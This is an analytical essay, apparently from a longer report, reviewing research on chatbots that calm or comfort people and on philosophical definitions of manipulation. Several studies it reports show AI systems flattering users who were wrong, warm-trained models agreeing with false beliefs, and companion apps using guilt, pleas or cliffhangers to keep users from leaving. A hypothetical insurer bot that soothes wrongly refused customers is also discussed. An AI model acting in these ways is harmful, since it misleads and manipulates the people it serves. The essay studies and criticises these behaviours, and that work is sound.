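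However, comparing a treatment with a waiting list can't show which part of the treatment helped. Therabot's users received daily prompts, spent hours writing about their troubles, and knew they were getting something new. The people on the waiting list knew they weren't, which may have discouraged them or led them to put off seeking other help. These differences could widen the gap in outcomes between the groups even if the chatbot's replies contributed little. A better trial would give the comparison group something equally engaging, such as a diary app or a chatbot that discusses unrelated subjects for the same number of hours. Heinz and colleagues call for an active comparison group and for a test against the same amount of in-person therapy.

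The comparison with a waiting list resembles the choice many people face. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Knowing that Therabot works better than waiting, whatever the reason, is useful to someone who would otherwise get no help. Other chatbots have also had favorable results. *From Dyads to Groups* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies and found that conversational agents reduced symptoms of depression and stress.

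The eight-week results are encouraging and suggest that the benefit lasts while people can use Therabot. But participants still had access to it at that point, so the results don't show whether the benefit would last without it.

Staff also intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate chatbot responses, such as medical advice, 13 times. A company with millions of users would need a very large staff to do the same. According to Dartmouth, the researchers warn that without oversight by clinicians, chatbots of this type can become dangerous to people in a mental health crisis.

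Therabot's success is therefore weak evidence about general assistants and companion apps. In Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), the researchers say that existing companion chatbots may be very engaging, but that their developers have neither trained them to treat clinical symptoms nor tested whether they can.

### Relief after a short conversation

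Many people who want comfort are healthy but upset about something that happened that day, and may want only a few minutes of conversation. Li and Shih studied this kind of help with 1,208 American employees. Each participant wrote at least 80 words about a recent incident at work that had made them angry, then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with GPT-4o, which tried to help them reinterpret the incident.

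The researchers varied whether the chatbot also validated participants' feelings and whether participants believed they were talking to a human expert called Emily Carter, who had a fake LinkedIn profile. To make the chat feel natural, the software took 30 to 50 seconds to answer and made occasional typing errors. The researchers revealed the deception at the end. The table shows how far anger fell and how well participants thought the conversation helped them regulate it, both on seven-point scales.

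| Who participants thought they were talking to | Validation | Fall in anger | Rated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | No | 0.92 | 3.45 |
| AI | Yes | 1.18 | 3.82 |
| Human expert | No | 1.24 | 4.03 |
| Human expert | Yes | 1.49 | 4.30 |

Li and Shih told the chatbot to include validation in every reply, so their experiment did not test whether the order of validation and reappraisal matters. UCLA Anderson Review's *AI Chatbots That Lead With Empathy Can Help Manage Workplace Anger* gives the mistaken impression that validation came first and reappraisal afterwards.

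Across all four groups, average anger fell from 5.31 to 4.10. The trial can't show that the chatbot caused the whole fall, because every group had a conversation. The researchers had just asked people to relive something infuriating, and anger revived this way may fade within minutes. Writing about the incident may also have helped.

The differences between the groups are better evidence. Among people who knew they were talking to AI, validation reduced anger by an extra 0.26 points (Cohen's d of about 0.18). Without validation, believing that the partner was human made a difference of 0.32 points (d of about 0.22). Both effects are small. Validation by the AI had no significant effect on a broader measure of negative feelings or on people's wish to continue the conversation.

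The AI label effect is people's tendency to value help less when they know it comes from a machine. Li and Shih cite nine earlier experiments in which people found the same empathetic messages less supportive and caring when the messages carried an AI label, so the effect is probably real. Its size in their own experiment is less certain. They excluded 87 people who had been told that Emily Carter was human but didn't believe it. Some presumably doubted her because her replies seemed mechanical, but people in the AI groups who had the same impression stayed in the analysis. This could make the human label look more helpful than it was.

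Participants rated the supposed human as more empathetic and supportive, and these ratings statistically accounted for all of her advantage in rated success. It is plausible that seeming more empathetic made her more successful, but participants gave all the ratings in the same survey, so those who felt better after the conversation may have rated her as more empathetic for that reason. Either way, the result gives companies an incentive not to tell customers they are talking to software, because customers who don't know may be easier to calm.

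Hu and colleagues tested whether talking to two AI agents helps people more than talking to one. In their first experiment, people recalled a conflict that had made them angry and a problem that frightened them, and discussed each with either one agent or two. When there were two, GPT-4o wrote both agents' messages together. The 140 people in the final analysis rated how much the conversations had helped, such as whether they felt better and more able to cope. Two agents averaged 5.39 out of 7 and one averaged 4.83 (d of about 0.34). People also felt more connected to the pair than to the single agent.

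The two later experiments weaken the evidence for this advantage. When Hu and colleagues compared groups of two, three and four agents, the number of agents made no significant difference. The basic two-agent version averaged 4.91 in that experiment and 4.82 in the third, both close to the single agent's score in the first. Different people took part each time, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the pair's initial lead may have been partly luck. The statistical test also treated each person's ratings of the two conversations as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

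The third experiment also varied whether each agent consoled or informed. Pairs with one agent in each role averaged 5.01 or 4.90, depending on which agent had which role. Pairs of consoling agents averaged 4.59, and pairs of informative agents averaged 4.30. Hu and colleagues count this as support for their hypothesis that the mix matters, but the overall P value was 0.087, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

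It is fairly well established that people feel somewhat better immediately after talking to a supportive chatbot. But neither research team contacted participants again, so their anger or fear could have returned by the next morning.

### Loneliness and dependence

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Participants reported how lonely they felt and how much they socialized, and answered questions about compulsive use and emotional dependence on the chatbot, such as whether being separated from it distressed them.

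After four weeks, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so either change could be due to holidays or the time of year, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and more prone to compulsive use, and they socialized less, even after the researchers accounted for their scores at the start. Heavy use may isolate people, but participants decided for themselves how long to talk. Someone whose relationship broke up in the second week would probably be lonelier at the end and have more reason to talk to a chatbot. The Gallup survey of young people left the same question open.

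The conditions the researchers assigned had tiny effects. People assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier on a four-point scale than people who chose their own topics, a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations. Giving up Instagram for five weeks improved people's emotional state by slightly more than that. Personal topics also made people slightly less dependent on the chatbot, which is surprising if intimate conversation is supposed to cause dependence.

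Users of either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but these advantages faded among people who used the chatbot for longer each day. Even this comparison is flawed, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which the voices themselves affected. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for people who typed. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can create or hide differences between the groups.

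The average participant used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. The results may not apply to people who confide in a chatbot for hours every night. They may not apply to teenagers either, as the researchers excluded anyone under 18.

For a parallel study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues used software to search more than 3 million real conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. According to OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the vast majority of conversations contained no signs of empathy, affection or support. Even among the heaviest voice-mode users, only a small group often had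 emotional conversations, and they were more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend.

A small share of ChatGPT's conversations can still involve many people. Consistent with this, one in ten American adults told Pew in 2026 that they use chatbots for emotional support. If dependence develops mainly in a small group, a company could truthfully report that its chatbot doesn't make the typical user lonelier, even as some of its most attached users get worse.

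### When the distress comes from a quarrel

A chatbot can also intervene in conversations between people. In *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired people who disagreed about gun policy and had them discuss it online. In some pairs, GPT-3, an early large language model, suggested ways for one person to rephrase messages before sending them. The suggestions made a message more polite, restated what the other person had written, or validated that person's view. The writer could accept, edit or ignore a suggestion.

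The suggestions improved how people rated the conversations and made them more willing to respect opposing views, without changing their opinions about guns. This should reassure anyone who worries that a de-escalation bot might quietly push people toward one side. But the results don't show whether either person became less angry. Writers also kept control of the final wording, which they would lose if a platform softened their messages automatically.

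More often, one party to a quarrel consults a chatbot alone, which may make reconciliation less likely. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users or flatter them too much. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, using only posts where the forum had judged that the poster was. On average, the models still endorsed the poster's actions 51% of the time.

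Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version endorsed what the person had done, and the other disapproved. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing version were about one point more convinced that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments in which another 1,605 people read a reply about an imagined conflict. In messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing advice.

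These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Perhaps the flattering chatbot left people as stubborn as usual, and the disapproving one made them humbler. Cheng and colleagues found it hard to write neutral replies because people often took them as approval. They also measured people's intentions right after the conversation, which may differ from what people did when they next saw the other person.

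Participants rated flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering chatbot more, and were about 13% more likely to want to use it again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings may therefore unintentionally make the models more sycophantic.

In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers told some people that the reply came from another person and others that it came from AI. Those told it was AI trusted it less, but the effect of its flattery on their judgment was not significantly weaker. Li and Shih's participants, by contrast, got less relief from a conversation when they knew their partner was AI. So knowing that a reply comes from a machine may make it less comforting without helping people resist its influence.

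A chatbot can validate a feeling without endorsing an action. It can tell a man that his anger at his sister makes sense and then ask how the argument looked to her. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues made some replies warm and humanlike and others machinelike. The difference in tone did not significantly affect how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so a friendly tone seems harmless in this respect as long as the advice is sound.

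### Warmth and false beliefs

Developers may find it hard to give a chatbot a warm tone without affecting its advice. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies, then tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

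The original models answered between 4% and 35% of the questions wrongly, depending on the test. Training them to be warm raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The article's abstract gives a much higher range of 10 to 30 points. When users mentioned one of their false beliefs, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11 points. In one example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees that it is flat.

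Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether any retraining would have done the same damage. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and the cold versions were about as accurate as the originals or better. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one scored lower on knowledge. A developer who relied on those tests would probably not notice that the warm models had become less accurate. When the researchers instructed models to be warm without retraining them, accuracy fell by a smaller amount and less consistently.

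All five models date from 2024, and developers may since have found ways to make models both warm and accurate. The researchers suggest training models on examples of skilled therapists disagreeing kindly. They also point out that emotional messages containing factual questions may be rare in real use, in which case their tests would exaggerate the risk.

When users expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the original models', but anger did not significantly change the gap. The extra risk therefore seems greater for a sad person who turns to a chatbot than for the insurer's angry customer. A sad person's false beliefs are often about herself, for instance that all her colleagues despise her. Ibrahim and colleagues tested beliefs with checkable answers, but if warm models agree as readily with beliefs like hers, a chatbot trained to sound caring may confirm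 the interpretation that reappraisal is supposed to change.

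## When emotional influence counts as manipulation

A warm chatbot that agrees with a sad user's false belief about herself may comfort her by leaving her mistaken. People would disagree about whether to call this manipulation or a badly made product. The choice matters because the argument's premise about control is most damaging if these systems change feelings through manipulation.

Calling something manipulation usually both describes and criticizes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. The philosopher Allen Wood gives a good reason to start with the first question. If "manipulation" just means wrongful influence, a critic who objects to a feed because it manipulates people has said only that it is wrong because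 it is wrong. Wood also describes a politician who silences a heckler through skillful manipulation instead of having security guards drag him out. Many people would admire her for it. A useful definition therefore has to identify manipulation by how the influence works and leave open whether manipulating someone for her own good is wrong.

### Appeals to emotion

An influence can work through emotion without being manipulative, so the three test cases are not manipulative merely because they work that way. A photograph of a diseased lung may make a smoker take seriously a risk she already knew about. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, gives the example of someone who vividly describes starving children so that a listener will feel as sad as their suffering deserves. This is ordinary moral persuasion. Emotions often help people notice what matters, as fear does when a tornado is coming.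 Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, point out that a negative emotion can be a rational response to an injustice.

We also can't draw up a list of manipulative techniques. A psychologist may use conditioning to help a patient want what she already believes she should do, and a cult leader may use it to make a recruit want to hand over his savings. Noggle concludes that the same technique can be therapy in one case and manipulation in another. So we can't tell from a chatbot's soothing tone alone whether it manipulates anyone.

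The definition of manipulation should also cover influence on feelings. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's tests of its model Gemini 3 Pro. It defines persuasion as influence aimed at changing beliefs or behavior, and manipulation as such influence when it deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India measured how far participants changed their views and choices about public policy, money and health. These measures suit a model that might give bad investment advice, but they would detect no effect from a system that made people calmer without changing what they believed or did.

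### Going around a person's reason

People often define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, but this definition is either too narrow or too broad. Taken literally, it best fits subliminal advertising as most people imagine it, in which a message flashes by too fast to notice and makes the viewer want a Coke, though real subliminal advertising almost certainly doesn't work that well. It excludes nearly everything people call manipulation, because someone whose friend makes her feel guilty still thinks about what to do. If the definition covers any non-rational influence, it includes too much. It would count a job candidate as manipulative for wearing a good suit to an interview, because he is trying to make an impression with something that is poor evidence of what he is like to work with.

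Manipulators can also rely on people to reason well. The philosopher Moti Gorin imagines a politician who doesn't care about the environment but finds that voters do. She gives them sound arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. The voters reasoned well and reached a true conclusion, yet she seems to have manipulated them.

Among the test cases, the feed comes closest to bypassing reason, since a user can't think about a post she never sees. But it doesn't interfere with her reasoning about the posts she does see. The chatbot gives its user another interpretation of what happened, which she can consider and reject. The complaints bot is a mixed case because the customer can assess its explanation of why claims are complicated, but its warmth makes no claim for her to assess.

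In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offered an influential alternative, defining manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits many cases in which people do think before they choose. Patients seem readier to agree to surgery, for instance, when they hear that 90% of people survive it than when they hear that 10% die. They deliberate, but don't notice how the wording affects them. The definition also explains why manipulation seems to threaten people's control over their own lives, since they can't reflect on an influence they can't detect.

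Guilt trips and nagging are obvious counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden. A teenager who begs for a new phone every evening hides neither what he is doing nor why. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but the teenager's intention is also obvious. Jongepier and Klenk mention that one could instead classify guilt trips as coercion. That saves the definition, but it stretches the meaning of "coercion" to include behavior as mild as sulking.

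The calming feed is a good example of hidden influence, because few people in the experiment on X noticed any effect. The influence seems hidden even though everyone knows by now that companies rank their feeds. Jongepier and Klenk raise this general knowledge as a possible objection, but suggest that a person can know about an influence in general without being aware of it while it is working. A tenant who knows that an algorithm orders her feed still won't know, unless the platform tells her, that her neighbors' posts about the rent increase are far down today because they sound angry.

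The chatbot's influence is much less hidden, since the user asks for comfort and can read everything it writes. The insurer's customer can also read everything the bot writes, but she may not realize that the insurer has tuned it to make people give up.

### Faulty feelings and pressure

Noggle compares manipulation to moving three levers in another person (belief, desire and emotion) away from their ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant. Desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. Philosophers call this the trickery account, and its best example is Iago, who makes Othello murderously jealous of a faithful wife. Noggle also gives a milder example, in which Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Peter is appropriately sad, but Paul dislikes Mary, so he tries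 to make Peter angry with her instead.

Lowering someone's emotion too far can also be manipulation. Noggle says that to decide whether Smith manipulates Jones by making him very angry, we would have to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. We would need to know the same things about someone who calms Jones. An insurer manipulates a customer if it knows that it wrongly refused her claim and sets out to make her less angry than she has reason to be.

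Noggle judges manipulators by their own view of what is appropriate. An insurer that sincerely believes it was right to refuse a customer's claim isn't manipulating her when it calms her, even if it is mistaken, just as a person who says something false in good faith isn't lying. He argues that a rule against manipulation would be pointless if people couldn't tell when they were breaking it. This standard is reasonable for friends and couples, but it gives a company a reason not to find out whether its customers' complaints are justified. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, judge influence by what is actually appropriate. By that standard, the insurer's complaints bot manipulates every customer whose fitting anger it calms, whatever the insurer believes.

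Trickery can't explain every case of manipulation, because some people who seem to have been manipulated feel what they should. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a politician who makes sexist remarks to anger his opponents, and their anger drives undecided voters toward him. Their anger is appropriate, but he has still used it to manipulate them. A feed tuned for clicks could do something similar with accurate reports of injustice. So even when an emotion is appropriate, the person who feels it may have been manipulated.

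Pressure can also manipulate people without any trickery. In another of Klenk's examples, a husband tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he has cooked. He doesn't deceive her. Some philosophers place manipulation between rational persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which applies a great deal. A patient who takes a drug only because her doctor would be upset if she refused is somewhere in the middle. This view explains nagging and peer pressure well, but it doesn't explain how Iago manipulates Othello, because he puts no pressure on him. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore claim only that it is one way to manipulate people.

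None of the three test systems has to use pressure. A complaints bot would pressure the customer if it made her feel rude for persisting or refused to continue until she adopted a calmer tone.

Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure doesn't explain why the same word applies to both. In a 2025 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Noggle suggests that both work by getting people to make mistakes. A tricked person acquires a faulty belief, desire or emotion, and a pressured person gives in against her better judgment. This explains why people regret giving in to nagging. It is less convincing about the husband's threat, because his wife may sensibly decide to accept a bad lunch to keep him safe.

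### Not caring whether people see the reasons

Klenk thinks that all manipulators choose a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see reasons for what they want her to do, think or feel. One can test for this by asking what they would have done if the method had revealed no reasons. Someone trying to persuade would have looked for another method, but a manipulator would have used it anyway. Klenk compares this with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's analysis of bullshit, in which a bullshitter, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether what he says is true.

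This account covers both the husband's threat and the politician's sexist remarks. It doesn't require unemotional argument, since a picture or a display of emotion can also help someone recognize a reason. Klenk applies the account to a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where children are most likely to take it. The manager wants what is good for the children and tells them nothing false, but he chose the arrangement for its effect on them, so Klenk counts it as manipulation.

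Some influence is inevitable, but that doesn't justify every influence someone chooses to exert. The manager might answer that the food has to go somewhere, and platforms can likewise argue that posts have to appear in some order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this defense with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door to make the rival miss his interview.

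A more serious problem is that the account covers so much. A man who hugs a crying friend at a funeral probably hasn't considered whether the hug will reveal any reasons to her. Jongepier and Klenk accept that comforting a friend is arguably manipulative, though they see nothing wrong with it, and Klenk also thinks lovers can manipulate each other legitimately. This is consistent, because Klenk's definition doesn't imply that manipulation is wrong. But if a hug is manipulation, calling a chatbot manipulative is only a weak criticism.

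Some philosophers doubt that manipulation has a definition. Shlomo Cohen argues that an influence is more manipulative the more it resembles operating a person like a machine, for example by exploiting her weaknesses or concealing what is going on. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics it is often better to identify which feature of an influence prompted the complaint and ask whether that feature is objectionable. The competing definitions help with this even if none is quite right, because they identify different features to look for.

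### How the test cases come out

| Account of manipulation | Feed that ranks angry posts lower | Chatbot that distressed people seek out | Complaints bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Probably: users can't weigh posts they never reach | Mostly not: users can reject its suggestions | Partly: its tone soothes without giving reasons |
| Hidden influence | Yes, unless the platform tells users | No | Only if the insurer conceals its aim |
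| Trickery (Noggle's version) | No, if the platform thinks the anger it prevents is excessive | No, if its makers think the reassurance is sound | Yes, if the insurer knows the anger is justified |
| Pressure | No | No, unless it makes leaving hard | Only if it makes persisting unpleasant |
| Carelessness about reasons | Yes, if any drop in anger will do | Yes, if its makers care only about mood | Yes, if any reply that ends the complaint will do |

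Judgments of the feed differ so much because an influence can be hidden and still leave people better informed. Suppose 2% of a town's residents are furious about a new bus lane and write half of the posts about it. Someone who reads these posts in an ordinary feed may conclude that the whole town is furious, and become angry herself. A calmer feed would give her a more accurate picture of her neighbors, although she wouldn't know that anyone had adjusted it. But if the furious 2% are shopkeepers whose businesses the bus lane will ruin, the same adjustment would hide the people with the best reason to object. A ranker that measures only how angry a post sounds would treat both cases the same. Piccardi and colleagues avoided part of this problem by looking for features such as support for partisan violence, rather than anger in general.

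With the complaints bot, by contrast, the customer sees every word, and every word may be true. Claims decisions are often complicated, and her frustration does make sense. But these facts distract her from the most important one, that the insurer owes her money. Noggle counts it as manipulation to deliberately distract people with true but irrelevant information. So a company can't clear itself by showing that its bot never lied and that the customer could read the whole conversation.

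The chatbot gets the mildest verdicts, mainly because its user came for help with her feelings. Farina, in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, warns that emotion-recognition software could be used to manipulate people, but accepts that someone who can't control how strongly she feels an emotion may want a system to steer her away from it. But the user's request doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will respond to her situation. Li and Shih's chatbot, for instance, wasn't instructed to check whether a user's anger was justified. On Klenk's account, the developers of such a chatbot would be manipulating people if they didn't care whether its suggestions fit the facts.

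### Companions that resist a goodbye

Some chatbots count as manipulative on nearly every account. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when users say they are leaving. In the three collections of conversations they checked, users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations. The researchers then tested six popular apps 200 times each. In each test, GPT-4o played the user for four pairs of messages, and then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two people classified the replies.

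PolyBuzz used an emotional tactic to try to keep the user in 59% of farewells, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish. The figure for all 1,200 farewells is 31%. No actual users were leaving, although the abstract describes the farewells as real.

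De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies at random, and people could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. The table shows how long they stayed and how much they wrote, on average.

| Reply to the farewell | Extra seconds | Extra messages |
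|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
| A hint that it has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.59 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye did. The hint produced nearly 16 times as many messages (the abstract gives 14), but this was three or four messages compared with almost none. The comparison probably makes the tactics look more powerful than they are, because an ordinary goodbye ends a conversation, while almost anyone who hears that there is one more thing will ask what it is. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they replied politely, as if they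 didn't want to offend the chatbot.

People who received the hint stayed partly out of curiosity, and anger helped explain why the tactics made people write more. Guilt explained none of the effect, although some replies seem designed to cause it. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that a 15-minute conversation may be too short for people to feel guilty about ending it. Someone who has confided in the same companion for a year might respond differently. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. The hint made people more curious, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than people who got an ordinary goodbye did.

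In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated the app. On a scale from 0 to 100, their intention to stop using it averaged 74 after the arm-grabbing reply, 70 after the plea, and 46 after a neutral reply. After the hint it averaged 43, which was not significantly different from the neutral reply, though people did find the hint more manipulative. The hint was also the tactic that kept people longest, so companies are unlikely to drop it for fear of losing customers.

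The plea reads "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" It pressures the user and invites her to feel guilty about a need that the software almost certainly doesn't have, while giving her no real reason to stay. But nothing about it is hidden, and one participant joked in reply that the chatbot would now stop existing. A definition that requires hidden influence therefore excludes one of the clearest cases of emotional manipulation by software, unless the company's interest in keeping people online counts as the hidden part. The plea differs from the three test cases because the user has just said what she wants, and the reply works against it without offering her any benefit.

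### Whether software can manipulate anyone

The test of companion apps can't show whether anyone at the companies wanted such replies. A developer may have asked for them, or a model may have learned them from fiction about possessive lovers or from training that rewarded long conversations. On Character.ai, users create many of the characters. De Freitas and colleagues note that most of the apps earn more when people stay longer, and that Flourish, which sold no premium features, used none of the tactics. This suggests that companies can avoid such replies, but one app is little evidence of why the others produce them.

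If manipulation requires an intention, it may matter a great deal where the replies came from. The philosopher Marcia Baron imagines someone who apologizes for manipulating a friend and adds that she didn't mean to or realize she was doing it. The apology sounds strange, which suggests that people don't manipulate each other by accident. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two requirements that might explain this. A manipulator may have to be capable of having intentions, or she may need a particular intention, such as to lead someone astray. The second, stricter requirement has plausible exceptions. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. They feel guilty, as some part of her seems to want, but she never consciously intends it.

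The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that, unlike Joan, has no mind. It tries out different notifications and page designs and keeps whichever ones increase purchases or time spent on a platform. It could easily settle on tactics that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would say that the algorithm manipulates users even though it intends nothing, while others would say that it only does something similar to manipulation. Still others trace the manipulation to designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it.

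The last answer, that the designers are to blame for carelessness, seems the best. If software can't manipulate people and its designers are responsible only for what they intend, a company could benefit from guilt trips without being responsible for them by letting an optimizer discover them. If the software is the manipulator, there is nobody to hold responsible. Blaming the designers for carelessness avoids both results, fits Klenk's account, and also covers designers who mean well. In *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025), he notes that an attempt to improve people's emotional well-being may still use manipulative means.

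A designer's good intentions therefore can't settle whether a system manipulates people. The objective the designer gave the system is better evidence, because it determines which replies training reinforces. Suppose an insurer sincerely wants satisfied customers and rewards its bot whenever a complaint ends with a high rating. The bot can get a high rating by having a wrong decision reversed or by making the customer feel better about it. If the second is easier, training will tend to produce a bot that soothes people, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

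But the measure doesn't settle the matter either, because the same reward would do much less damage if the company required a person to review every refused claim before the bot tried to calm anyone. Counting suspicious phrases in the bot's replies isn't enough, either. In some of their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini only a covert goal, and in others they told it to use manipulative tactics. How often the model used such tactics didn't consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behavior.

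A more direct test would adapt Klenk's question about what the manipulator would have done if the method had revealed no reasons. The insurer could give its bot two sets of equally angry complaints that differ only in whether the claims were rightly or wrongly refused. A bot that responds to reasons should tell the wrongly refused customers that they have a case and help them pursue it. If it calms both groups equally well and sends both away, its success in calming them doesn't depend on whether they have reason to be angry. An insurer that kept using the bot after seeing this result could no longer claim to be unaware of the problem.

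## Whether a good aim excuses the influence

Suppose you are feeling down and a friend secretly slips a mood-boosting drug into your coffee. The philosopher Thomas Douglas describes this case in *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a short essay about his book on interference with people's minds. Even if the drug is harmless and you have a better afternoon because of it, you could fairly complain when you found out. Critics of calming feeds and chatbots can make a similar complaint, which rests on three premises:

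1. Adults have authority over their own emotional lives.
2. Anyone who changes an adult's emotions by means she could not readily notice or endorse overrides that authority.
3. Benefiting her does not by itself give permission to do this.

It follows that there is a moral reason against influencing people in this way, even when it helps them.

This conclusion is weaker than the claim that such influence is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Few philosophers would say he should let the bomb explode. Many would say that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an act but that something more important can outweigh it. A still weaker view is that manipulation is only presumed wrong, and that some circumstances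 cancel this presumption completely, as when an actor makes an audience cry.

If the interrogator's reason not to manipulate is only outweighed, not canceled, he should still prefer an honest method that would work as well. Likewise, a platform that cites the benefits of a hidden calming influence to defend it has to explain why it couldn't achieve them openly.

### Authority over one's own mind

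People can have authority over their emotions even though they can't choose them at will. They don't choose their heartbeat either, and others still have no right to interfere with it. Douglas, in *Protecting Minds*, argues that everyone has a right against interference with their mind, much like the right against interference with their body. He thinks this right best explains why certain influences seem wrong, and he also derives it from the idea that people own themselves, and therefore their minds. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, quote the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which already protects everyone's "physical and mental integrity".

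People constantly affect each other's minds, so such a right needs limits. Douglas applies it only to influences that work through processes that don't respond to reasons for or against the change. The drug in the coffee would lift your gloom whether or not you had reason to be gloomy, whereas good news cheers you up by giving you a reason. He thinks some psychological techniques can also violate the right, including loot boxes (packages of random prizes) in computer games. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* goes further and holds that the only fully permissible ways to influence someone's thinking are those that try to engage her reason. If that rule covered feelings too, you would need a justification for putting on soothing music when a friend is upset, which is hard to believe.

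*Neurorights in question* (Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel, 2024) argues that some experts define mental integrity so broadly that violations are everywhere, which trivializes the serious ones. *In defence of mental integrity* (Aas) responds to this objection and to the charge that more familiar rights already provide the same protection. *The mystery of mental integrity* (Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues) proposes a narrower account for technologies that act on the brain. On this account, the threat comes from bypassing people's reasoning in ways that reliably alienate them from their own mental states.

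According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), the right that Douglas defends covers only actions that "significantly alter" mental states. The Facebook experiment, which changed about one word in a thousand, might be too small to count, though it could still be wrong for other reasons. But Douglas thinks the size of an interference may also depend on how important the mental state is. A state can be important because much of a person's mental life depends on it, or because she identifies with it, as she might with her attachment to a friend who died long ago. A flash of irritation at a stranger's post is usually unimportant in both ways. A person's attitude to the half of the country that votes differently is more important, so a ranker that shifts it by two degrees out of 100 may be the more serious interference.

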